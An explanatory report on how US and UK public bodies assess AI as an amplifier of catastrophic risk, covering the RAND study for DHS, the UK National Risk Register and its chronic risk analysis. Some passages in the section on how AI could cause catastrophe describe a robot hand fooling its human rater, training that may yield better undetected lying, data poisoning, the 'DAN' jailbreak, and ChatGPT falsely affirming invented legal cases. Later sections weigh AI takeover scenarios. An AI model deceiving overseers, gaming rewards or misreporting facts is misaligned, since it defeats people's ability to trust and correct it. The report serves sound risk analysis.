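# How governments and public institutions assess AI as an amplifier of catastrophic risk

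## What it means for AI to amplify a catastrophic risk

Governments and international bodies assess the events that could most harm their populations, such as nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and the failure of essential infrastructure. In recent years they have added artificial intelligence (AI) to these assessments. Officials often describe it as a risk amplifier, meaning that it raises the likelihood or severity of a disaster that has another direct cause. For example, an AI system might give a military commander a false warning of attack, and the commander might respond by launching missiles that cause the actual destruction.

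The broadest account of AI as a risk amplifier comes from *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security. It assesses AI alongside five other hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Those five cause damage through physical processes, such as collision, infection or eruption. Willis and colleagues argue that AI has no such process of its own and acts on other risks "like pouring gas on a fire", mainly on risks that arise from human decisions. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, British officials had similarly judged, in the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create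 wholly new ones". They looked only as far as 2025 and excluded military uses, so their judgement doesn't cover the systems of 2026 or nuclear weapons.

Risk analysts have also used this language for risks other than AI. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) has a section on climate change as "an amplifier of hazards", in the same chapter as a section on AI. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) gives two examples of the same relation. Climate change makes severe weather more likely and more damaging, and antimicrobial resistance worsens outbreaks of infectious disease.

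Whether assessors treat AI as a hazard or as a factor in other hazards affects how they count harm and who plans for it. An assessor who lists AI as a separate risk and also raises the figures for nuclear war and pandemics because of AI counts the same harm twice, while one who does neither leaves it out. A factor spread over many hazards can also easily end up with no plan of its own. In February 2026 the British MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, would include loss of control, meaning situations in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. In a reply republished on the site Parallel Parliament (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis said that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, that the separate analysis of chronic risks covers it, and that the government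 keeps the register's risks under review. In UK usage a chronic risk is a continuous challenge that erodes security or prosperity over years, while an acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response. As long as AI is classed as a chronic risk, emergency planners have no scored loss-of-control scenario to prepare for.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A third, looser term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", includes anything that may cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, even if the failure is not global. Congress's examples of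 such threats include the use and development of emerging technologies, along with pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes. Congress therefore listed emerging technologies as a threat in their own right, while the researchers who carried out the assessment concluded that AI acts primarily through the other threats.

Researchers usually define existential risk more widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the academic study of the subject, included outcomes that leave people alive but "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *What is existential security*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three forms this could take: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia from which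 it never escapes. The difference matters for AI in particular. If people survived but permanently lost control of their future to AI systems, Ord would call the result an existential catastrophe, but under the letter of the US statute it would be a global catastrophe at most.

Willis and colleagues reduce the contrast by reading the statutory terms broadly, to include social stability and human capability as well as deaths. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, kept to the statutory wording when interpreting their findings and concluded that climate change carries serious risks but is not an existential risk. A reader who prefers Ord's definition would also need to determine whether warming could cause a collapse with no recovery.

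The lower boundary is also unclear. A paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction counts a disaster as a global catastrophe if it causes more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Willis and colleagues note that cancer kills about 10 million people every year. The threshold therefore seems meant for new, sudden events. It would miss slow harms, which Willis and colleagues say include the gradual spread of AI through critical infrastructure.

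### The existential risk factor

Ord also set out the amplifier idea in philosophical terms in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* follows him in defining an existential risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it. His leading example of a risk factor is war between great powers, which he thinks could contribute as much existential risk as all natural hazards combined, mostly by increasing other risks. He measures both factors and hazards in percentage points of existential risk, so they can be compared directly. They cannot be added together, though, because the points a factor contributes are already counted in the totals for the hazards it affects.

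Ord's term is narrower than "risk amplifier" as officials use it, because it covers only the probability of existential catastrophes. Governments also want to know whether AI would increase the likelihood or severity of smaller catastrophes, such as a pandemic that kills one person in a thousand. Researchers use Ord's term loosely, too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions an earlier classification that treats nuclear weapons, pandemics and even unaligned artificial general intelligence (a broadly capable AI whose goals differ from people's) as existential risk factors, although most writers would call these hazards.

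### Three ways of amplifying

AI can raise the chance that a disaster happens at all. For example, it could produce a false warning of attack, or it could supply missing technical knowledge to a would-be attacker who would otherwise have given up.

AI can also increase the severity of a disaster that would have happened anyway. The UK Government expected generative AI to "increase sharply the speed and scale of some threats". For example, a criminal group that already planned to hack into hospital networks may now reach more of them in less time, so the damage could grow even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

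Finally, AI can weaken a society's ability to respond. The same British paper warned that synthetic media could erode public trust in government. Willis and colleagues list confidence in the institutions that plan for pandemics as one way to reduce a pandemic's severity, and people who think a genuine health warning is fake will not act on it. AI plays no part in the origin of the disease in this case, so an assessor who looked only at origins would miss its effect.

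These effects overlap, since a poor response makes almost any disaster more severe, but they are worth separating because they call for different defences. Using solar storms as an example, Willis and colleagues list four kinds of protection: relying less on electricity, hardening the grid, keeping spare transformers, and storing food for the recovery. An amplifier can undo any of these without affecting the others. In 2020, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg similarly divided defence against extinction into prevention, response and resilience.

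### The arithmetic of a multiplier

For likelihood, the idea fits in a short formula. Let *p* be the baseline risk, meaning the annual probability of a given disaster as it would be without AI's contribution, and let AI multiply it by *k*. The chance of getting through one year without the disaster is 1 − *kp*. If every year carries the same chance and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *kp*)^*T*, so the chance of at least one disaster in that time is

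1 − (1 − *kp*)^*T*.

In an invented example, a disaster has a baseline risk of 0.5% a year. Without AI (*k* = 1), the chance of it happening within 30 years is about 14.0%. If AI raises the annual risk by half (*k* = 1.5), the 30-year chance is about 20.2%, an increase of roughly six percentage points. AI may also lower a risk, for example by helping doctors to spot an outbreak early, and *k* then falls below 1. At *k* = 0.8, the 30-year chance would be about 11.3%. An assessor needs the net multiplier after both kinds of effect, and the evidence for the two often comes from different fields.

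The same multiplier adds much more risk to a high baseline than to a low one. The table applies *k* = 1.5 to the invented disaster and to two rates derived from figures in Willis and colleagues. The first is their annual probability of a supervolcanic eruption, 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, which serves only as an example of a very rare event, because AI is not thought to cause eruptions. The second is based on the published estimates they report for the chance of nuclear war this century, which range from negligible to more than 80%. An 80% chance over a hundred years corresponds to a constant annual probability of about 1.6%.

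| Baseline risk per year | Chance over 30 years without AI | Chance over 30 years with *k* = 1.5 | Added by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0067% (as rare as a supereruption) | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.1 points |
| 0.5% (invented) | 14.0% | 20.2% | about 6 points |
| 1.6% (high estimate for nuclear war) | 38% | 52% | about 13 points |

A multiplier of 1.5 thus matters greatly for a likely disaster and hardly at all for a rare one. For a small baseline the added chance is close to (*k* − 1)*pT*, so it grows in proportion to *p*. (The proportion breaks down when the disaster is nearly certain anyway, because there is then little room left for AI to add anything.)

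The nuclear row also shows why an unknown baseline leaves the added risk unknown. Even if AI were known to raise the annual risk of nuclear war by exactly half, the added risk over 30 years could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 percentage points, because baseline estimates run from negligible to 1.6% a year. In practice nobody knows *k* either. Willis and colleagues use the term deep uncertainty for conditions in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. They also warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability, which is easy to forget when an official document gives no number.

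The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it holds *k* fixed, although AI systems and their uses change from year to year. A fuller version would give each year its own *p* and *k* and multiply together the yearly chances of avoiding disaster. Second, it covers only likelihood. Including severity requires another multiplier, applied to the loss. With invented numbers again, a disaster that becomes 50% more likely and 20% more destructive carries 1.8 times the expected annual loss. Where a definition of catastrophe sets a threshold, as the 10-million-death one does, greater severity can also push an ordinary disaster past it, so the number of catastrophes can rise even if the number of events does not.

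### How assessors work

A scored register lists a country's serious risks and rates each for likelihood and impact, so that a flood and a terrorist attack can appear on one chart. The best-known register is the UK's. The UK Government calls its internal version, the National Security Risk Assessment, its "single, authoritative articulation" of the most serious acute risks. For each risk, planners score a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Registers suit events with a beginning and an end. An amplifier has neither, and can appear on the chart only through changes to other risks' scores, where a reader may not notice it. The UK Government found traditional probabilistic assessment less effective for its 26 chronic risks, which include AI's impacts, and used scenarios and maps of how risks interact.

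Pathway narratives trace how a catastrophe could come about and need not give it a probability. Willis and colleagues used this method for the US assessment, asking what processes produce each hazard, what would follow, what people could do and how good the evidence is. A narrative shows which links in a causal chain experts understand and where someone could break the chain. This makes the method well suited to studying an amplifier, which acts only through those links. However, a detailed story can seem more likely than it is, and two equally vivid stories may differ in probability by a factor of a thousand. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes a related approach, describing several possible futures for policymakers to plan against.

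In an evidence review, a panel gathers and weighs published research. After 30 nations agreed at the 2023 summit to build a shared evidence base, the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a synthesis of the literature on advanced AI. A second edition followed in 2026, and the trade magazine Security Management described it in *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Reviews are the most transparent of these methods because readers can trace a claim to the study behind it. However, they are limited by the available research. Experiments on AI usually test a single step, such as whether a model helps a novice with a laboratory task, and seldom test the whole sequence of steps leading to a disaster.

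Expert elicitation fills the gap with judgement. Organisers ask specialists or skilled forecasters for probabilities in a structured way, often over several rounds, and then combine the answers. This produces the *p* and *k* that the formula needs, but it is unclear how far to trust them. In one exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs such surveys, specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, twice the 4% given by a group of forecasters with strong records, even though people have studied this hazard for eighty years. Willis and colleagues expected elicitation to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, and they did not make probabilities the main product of their assessment.

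## The US global catastrophic risk assessment of 2024

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence authorisation law, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with senior officials from across the government, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Department of Energy and NASA. An earlier version of the bill would have given the work to a committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*. The committee would also have reported on whether existing plans could keep the government running through each risk, but Congress left this out of the assessment's final list of tasks.

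The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and FEMA sought help from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research centre that RAND operates for the department, where Willis and colleagues summarised what researchers know about the six hazards. RAND presented the findings in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, about ten months after Congress's deadline for a first report.

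The study carries a disclaimer that its results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy". Pielke nevertheless wrote that DHS had published the assessment, and in the newsletter version of his article he called it "a new U.S. government assessment". It is more accurate to call it a study that the government commissioned from outside researchers, and DHS did not commit itself to their conclusions about AI.

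### What Congress asked for

The U.S. Code requires the assessment to include expert estimates of the cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates for likelihood and consequences. The assessment must also analyze the most worrying individual threats, with estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible", and list all potential threats, however unlikely. It must forecast any significant change in the risk over ten years, qualitatively and quantitatively.

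Congress asked for estimates of the risk from individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it attached no such condition to the cumulative estimate. Willis and colleagues included the individual estimates in their list of tasks, with the condition, but left out the cumulative one. They found that global catastrophic risk has grown in recent years and will probably grow further in the coming decade, but they gave no figure for the overall risk.

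Congress had named threats from "emerging technologies" in general, which the team took to mean only AI and synthetic biology. The team covered synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics, so AI was the only emerging technology with its own chapter.

### Pathways, consequences and evidence

The researchers used only unclassified, nonsensitive literature, which they found through keyword searches of research databases. This restriction probably matters most for nuclear forces and biological weapons programmes, where governments hold unpublished evidence.

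After tracing the pathways to each disaster, the team considered four categories of consequence.

| Category | What it covers | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years | Millions or fewer; tens of millions; hundreds of millions; billions or more |
| Ecosystem instability | Disruption of the natural systems on which people depend | Minor degradation; significant degradation; shift to a fundamentally different state; destruction |
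| Societal instability | Disruption of economies and governments | Economic losses and governance failures "of varying degrees", with no fixed steps |
| Reduced human capability | Loss of health, of ties to other people and of control over one's surroundings | Minor; significant; complete |

Besides mortality, the scales cover geographic extent, from regional to global, and duration, from months to centuries. Willis and colleagues looked beyond deaths because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still stop a society from functioning. This suits AI because many of its possible harms would not appear in a death toll. At a RAND event, which RAND reported on in March 2024, team member Benjamin Boudreaux similarly said that AI might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and people's control over their lives.

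However, the scales are vaguest in the two categories that matter most for slow harms from AI. The scale for societal instability has no fixed steps, and the assessment deliberately avoids a precise definition of human capability because people disagree about what a diminished human life would be. The method can therefore include these harms but gives little help in judging their size.

A more basic difficulty is that the hazard chapters cover only direct effects, although the assessment acknowledges that indirect effects also deserve study. This works for an asteroid, which does its damage by hitting the Earth, but not for an amplifier. If a faulty warning from an AI system led to a nuclear war, the deaths would count as direct effects of the war. The AI chapter's overview table gives no mortality figure.

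The researchers wrote a short verdict on the evidence for each hazard instead of giving it a numerical score. They also placed examples on a chart by the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the consequences. The next table lists these verdicts beside the likelihoods in their summary.

| Hazard | Reported likelihood | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large asteroid or comet, about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
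| Supereruption | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they happen; limited knowledge of when, where and with what global effects |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust near-term temperature predictions; much uncertainty about tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to more than 80% this century | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less predictable |
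| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics; little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

AI has the weakest evidence of the six risks. Researchers have since done more modelling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* is one attempt, and it reviews earlier work, including a model of the main routes to a catastrophe from artificial superintelligence. Such models set out the steps that would lead to a disaster, but most of the data needed to estimate how likely each step is remains missing.

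### The case against probabilities

A section of the study explains why probabilities are not its main product. One reason is that there is too little evidence, since AI is new, supereruptions are rare and the last one was long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Willis and colleagues say that for the foreseeable future they would have low confidence in any probability given for risks like these, whatever its source.

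The researchers also object to using probabilities to compare the hazards. Supereruptions come from geological processes, while the risk of nuclear war depends on what governments decide, and the two risks are assessed from different kinds of evidence. They think that a comparison based mainly on probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

They prefer pathway narratives, which some risk researchers call storylines. People tend to understand events better than odds, and planners can also test a storyline, for example by asking whether a proposed safeguard would still work if an earlier one had failed.

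These are good reasons for including storylines but weaker reasons for leaving out numbers. The objection to comparison applies to ranking the hazards by a single figure, not to printing a probability next to the storyline and the evidence rating, which the researchers themselves do for several hazards. Their range for nuclear war is too wide to plan with, but readers can see from it how far apart the published estimates are.

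The assessment also reports probabilities for AI. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The median was also 5% in an identical survey of 352 researchers in 2016, and 2% in a similar survey of 296 in 2019. These figures don't fit a 30-year assessment because "long-run" has no date. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of whom had expertise in AI, estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050.

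That last figure covers almost exactly the period Congress asked about. Over 30 years, the rates in the table give a chance of about 0.2% for a supereruption and 0.0003% for a large asteroid or comet. Taken at face value, the 5% would make an AI catastrophe about 25 times as likely as a supereruption. Willis and colleagues don't make this comparison, which calls for caution because the volcanic rate comes from a geological record, while the AI figure is a collection of opinions. Many of the 80 participants had a background in studying existential risk, so they may have been more worried than other experts. The similar medians across the three surveys don't show that the estimates are accurate, because researchers in one field can share the same mistake for years.

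The researchers still make judgements about likelihood without using numbers. They call one route from AI to nuclear war the "least likely" and another "much likelier". They also write that AI is about as likely as people are to cause a global environmental catastrophe, "which seems high as it is". Such judgements are harder to check than numbers, because two readers can take "high" to mean quite different things and nobody can later work out whether the forecast was good.

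DHS and FEMA also have to divide money and staff among hazards, and any division implies some view of how likely each hazard is. The researchers note that ambiguity about likelihood adds to disagreement over priorities. The assessment would probably have been most useful if it had given ranges, said who produced them and marked the AI range as low confidence. Other groups have been more willing to publish figures. For example, experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, although they used a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

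Analysts can also break a risk into parts without giving a probability. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. In its example, AI tools speed up several steps of a cyberattack, from scouting the target to writing the code that exploits a weakness. The attackers' intentions stay the same but their capability grows, so AI mainly changes the threat. This framework suits the study of AI as an amplifier better than a separate AI chapter does, because analysts can use it to identify which of the three parts AI changes for any hazard, though not how large the change is.

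### Two kinds of uncertainty

The case against probabilities depends partly on a distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and its wording could mislead readers who know the terms. Risk analysts normally use "aleatory" for randomness in the process itself, such as the roll of a fair die, which study cannot remove, and "epistemic" for uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, which research can reduce.

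Willis and colleagues appear to reverse these meanings. They say aleatory uncertainty concerns factors that are in principle "known or knowable", and epistemic uncertainty concerns factors that are "both unknown and not knowable". Their example of aleatory uncertainty is the chance of a large asteroid or comet hitting the Earth, which astronomers can estimate through observation and orbital modelling. In standard usage, uncertainty about whether a particular asteroid will hit is mostly epistemic, because its orbit follows physical laws and better observations reduce the uncertainty.

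On a more charitable reading, the researchers may mean that uncertainty is epistemic until someone can describe it with a probability distribution, and aleatory after that. This would explain their remark that research sometimes turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, but it doesn't fit well with "not knowable", since research could not convert something that nobody can ever know.

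The choice of label matters for AI because it could affect policy. In the standard sense, much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is epistemic, so a government has good reason to fund research. An official who applied the study's definition would class the same uncertainty as unknowable and might conclude that research is pointless. The researchers clearly do not intend this, because they recommend a larger federal research programme to reduce the uncertainty. Their main conclusions would not change if they dropped both terms.

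### How AI could lead to a catastrophe

Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop were the team members responsible for AI. Their chapter describes two ways AI could lead to a catastrophe despite having no physical effect of its own. People could use AI to cause one deliberately, or an AI system with influence over something important could act in ways that conflict with human goals, without anyone intending harm.

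According to Willis and colleagues, information from an AI system makes an attacker more dangerous only to the extent that the attacker couldn't get it elsewhere and that lack of information was the main obstacle. A well-informed chatbot adds little if the attacker mostly lacks materials or practical skill.

The chapter has more detail on failures of the systems themselves, such as specification failures, in which the goal that developers give a system does not fully capture what they want. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a human observer rewarded a robot hand for grabbing a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked to the observer like a successful grab. Developers face the same problem when they train a system to be honest. They can penalise only the lies they detect, so training may produce a system that is better at lying undetected.

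A robustness failure happens when a system meets inputs unlike those in its training. In one study of face-analysis software, the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. More than 80% of the people in the training data had lighter skin. Attackers can also cause failures. Researchers have corrupted a system by tampering with only 0.1% of its training data, and others put stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car's vision system no longer recognised it.

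Such errors can be hard to find and fix. Developers often can't see why a system produced a given output, and users tend to trust it too much. The researchers cite a lawyer who filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. Fixing a fault may require retraining the system, which takes time and money and may only hide the fault.

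All of these examples are well documented, but none came close to a catastrophe. They support the claim that AI systems fail in ways their makers do not expect. For a catastrophe, people would also have to put such a system in a position to cause enormous harm and be unable to catch the error in time. The chapter has much less evidence for those two conditions.

The chapter's descriptions of AI capabilities are out of date. It cites BERT, GPT-4 and PaLM as examples of large language models, and describes a trick from ChatGPT's early days in which users typed "DAN", for "do anything now", to get around the safeguards. It also classes existing systems as narrow AI, whose outputs are relevant to a single cognitive domain. This was already a poor description of chatbots in 2024, and it does not fit the leading models of 2026. The chapter's explanations of how systems fail have held up much better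 because they do not depend on a particular level of capability.

### The verdict on human disempowerment

The researchers consider the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe deeply uncertain. They point out that even global nuclear war has no credible probability distribution, and that AI adds new failure points and makes decisions harder to understand. They have no reliable value for either the baseline *p* or the multiplier *k* in the previous section's formula.

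Willis and colleagues are more definite about an AI takeover, in which a highly capable system would take power and resources away from people who could no longer control it. They say there is "no compelling evidence" that this could occur in the next 30 years, and they call its likelihood over a longer period, such as a century, unknowable. They add that even if people lost control of such a system, it is unclear how this would lead to a catastrophe, and they describe the existing hypotheses as thought exercises.

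The verdict sounds more reassuring than its evidence allows. A footnote to the sentence about the next 30 years cites two works, neither of which is a study of takeover. One is about whether sudden jumps in the abilities of language models are real, which is somewhat relevant because smooth progress would give people more warning. The other is about AI consciousness, which has almost no relevance because the takeover argument, as the researchers summarise it, depends on an AI's superior intelligence, its different goals and its ability to act.

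The reasoning also has a gap. The researchers found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of any kind on AI catastrophe, so they were bound to find no compelling evidence either that a takeover could happen soon or that it could not. Their warning elsewhere against treating low confidence as low probability applies to this verdict too.

They pose a stronger challenge when they ask what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a global catastrophe. Anyone who thinks a takeover is likely should be able to describe the steps. RAND researchers took up that question in a 2025 study of extinction.

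### Amplification without evidence of catastrophe

The summary's first finding on AI is that it "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In the AI chapter, however, Willis and colleagues write that there is "simply inadequate evidence" that the dynamics AI adds would lead to global catastrophic risks within the study's time frame.

The summary and the chapter can be partly reconciled. AI might make nuclear war slightly more likely without making it likely, so its amplifying effect could be real but too weak to matter much within 30 years. On this reading, the summary describes how AI could amplify the risk, while the chapter addresses the size of that effect.

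But the wording also differs between the main text of the AI chapter and the summary. In the main text, AI "has the potential to amplify" catastrophic risks and could also reduce some of them, for example by improving people's ability to detect pandemics. The summary's headline finding presents the amplification as fact and omits the reductions. The main text's version is better supported. The chapter's evidence consists of plausible mechanisms and small-scale failures, which show how *k* could rise above 1 but do not establish that AI's net effect on any of the three hazards is already above 1, or how large that effect is. Inadequate evidence of a large effect also doesn't show that the effect is small.

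The study is also inconsistent about how AI risk will change over the coming decade. A table in the final chapter marks it as "increasing", and the overview table in the AI chapter describes the risks as continuing to grow, but in the AI chapter's text they only "might increase". The final chapter's text lists only nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as increasing. AI is not included because the uncertainties make it "difficult to determine anticipated changes in risk with any confidence".

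The researchers most likely expect the risk to rise but do not know by how much. The study's summary comes closest to this reading, since it groups AI with the growing risks and then describes the extent of the change as hard to determine. Willis and colleagues think the risk might grow as the technology advances, but might shrink with global agreement on rules and better methods for building safe systems. Their forecast therefore depends on whether governments and developers act, which a one-word table entry cannot show.

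### Response, recovery and the catastrophic incident annex

For each hazard, the researchers listed measures that would prevent a disaster, interrupt it, reduce its severity or help people recover. For AI, the preventive measures include developing trustworthy systems and pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. The measures for interrupting a developing failure include keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release and being able to roll them back. The entry for reducing severity is blank, and the entry for response and recovery reads "not applicable", because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

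This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is mainly an amplifier. If AI made a pandemic more likely, the response would be the same as for any other pandemic, and the same table lists measures for that, such as faster development of treatments and vaccines. For nuclear war it lists stockpiles of food and medical supplies. People who lose their water supply need water whether a storm, a foreign army or a faulty AI system cut it off. "Not applicable" makes sense only for a catastrophe that AI causes in some unknown way, without acting through another hazard. Willis and colleagues come close to acknowledging this in their final chapter, where they write that stronger civil defence and government capacity would help against many and possibly all of the hazards.

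The 2024 assessment advises governments to develop plans for a hazard once they have adequate evidence to assess its risk. Because the evidence on AI is not yet adequate, governments would need to do more research before developing plans, although the assessment also advises them to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research can't resolve.

Congress had already required a plan that does not depend on the cause. Under the Act, DHS must add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the documents that coordinate federal agencies in an emergency. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting the basic needs of civilians after a catastrophic incident. The U.S. Code sets out severe assumptions for it:

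- Catastrophic incidents have destroyed or shut down several levels of critical infrastructure, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water.
- State and local governments are in equal difficulty or largely unable to function.
- The emergency has exceeded what those governments can handle under existing disaster law.
- The military cannot help much, for example because it is fighting an armed or cyber conflict.

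A large failure involving AI could produce these conditions. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down power and communications across several states, FEMA could use the annex without first determining how much AI had contributed. A strategy that met Congress's requirements would therefore fill much of the gap left by "not applicable". It would help less with slow harms, such as a gradual loss of human control over institutions, because the annex deals with incidents.

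Congress set no deadline for the annex. FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex being in place, and DHS must report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so a delay to the annex postpones both deadlines. Congress also gave the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. The duties were still in force, with no amendments noted, in the U.S. Code text that the Government Publishing Office certified in June 2025.

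The AI chapter describes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a step towards safer development, partly because it made developers share safety test results with the government and directed agencies to assess the dangers of AI to critical sectors. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress requires a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. Until then, DHS planners will be working with a description of AI from 2024 unless the department commissions an update.

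## The UK risk register and the analysis of chronic risks

The UK revises its list of serious risks much more often than every ten years, the interval Congress allows. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* came out in August 2023, and new editions followed in January 2025 and July 2026. Since the 2025 edition, officials have also been able to reassess individual risks whenever the evidence changes. This ought to suit a technology that develops as quickly as AI, but officials have classed AI as a chronic risk throughout and assess it separately.

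### How officials score a risk

The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that government departments and local emergency planners use. A department or other public body is responsible for each risk, and its staff write the reasonable worst-case scenario with help from experts. The scores apply only to that scenario. For the pandemic entry in 2026, officials assume that up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The likelihood score is therefore the chance of a pandemic that bad, not of any pandemic.

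Panels of specialists from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the draft. They point out uncertainties, supply missing information and help resolve inconsistent scores. The assessment behind the 2023 register drew on 25,000 pieces of data. Officials finished it in autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, the period is only two years because the threats can change more quickly. The responsible department estimates the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, models and expert analysis. For malicious risks, analysts assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into one percentage. AI could change at least two of these, since better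 tools make attackers more capable and organisations that build AI into essential systems may make themselves more vulnerable.

Officials assess impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. They score each from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into an overall impact score. They score likelihood separately, so a risk can score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. The table shows the bands for likelihood and impact, with the thresholds for deaths, casualties and cost that the government published in 2023 and 2025.

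| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

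(Some of the casualty bands overlap in the original.) The 2026 guide has no such thresholds, but officials seem to have kept the scale. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the 2026 edition, *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, gives figures for a "moderate" impact that match the earlier ones.

"Catastrophic" thus has a much lower threshold in the register than in the study of global risks. More than 1,000 deaths are enough, compared with 10 million in the United Nations paper discussed earlier. Because 5 is the highest score, an event that kills 2,000 people and one that kills two million both get a 5 for deaths.

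Officials also score risks mainly by their effects within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives a nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies an impact score of 4, one below the score for a pandemic. This makes sense for a department that has to prepare British hospitals and power stations, but the scores don't show how severe a catastrophe would be globally.

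### AI as a chronic risk, 2023 to 2025

In the 2023 edition, officials left chronic risks out of the scored register for the first time, to make it easier for emergency planners to use. Their examples of chronic risks included AI, which they said could increase misinformation and, if the country handled the technology badly, weaken its economic competitiveness. Neither effect is a catastrophe, but officials added that AI also had implications for acute risks.

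The 2025 National Risk Register repeats the passage on these effects almost word for word. It also lists eleven changes to individual risks since 2023, including updated scenarios for cyber attacks on health care and transport, but does not connect any of them with AI. By then the government had completed a separate analysis of chronic risks, but it was still classified.

The government published a version of its chronic risks analysis in July 2025, with a four-page entry on AI. The entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It reports that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, but the source for this figure is a review from 2023.

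Most of the harms in the entry are social or economic. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and automation can put people out of work and reduce income tax receipts. Criminals can use generative AI for fraud and to produce images of child sexual abuse. Attackers can also tamper with training data (data poisoning).

Officials thought that, in the short term, disinformation made with AI could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people who had lost their jobs to automation. They also expected that easier access to AI, particularly to models that anyone can download, could help less skilled attackers. They were unsure how many jobs would disappear in the longer term, and warned that an AI arms race could make it harder to reach international agreement on misuse of the technology.

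The part of the entry closest to the idea of a risk amplifier is a diagram of example connections. It links AI to five other chronic risks:

- serious and organised crime
- fraud
- misinformation
- the dominance of large technology companies
- harm to vulnerable people

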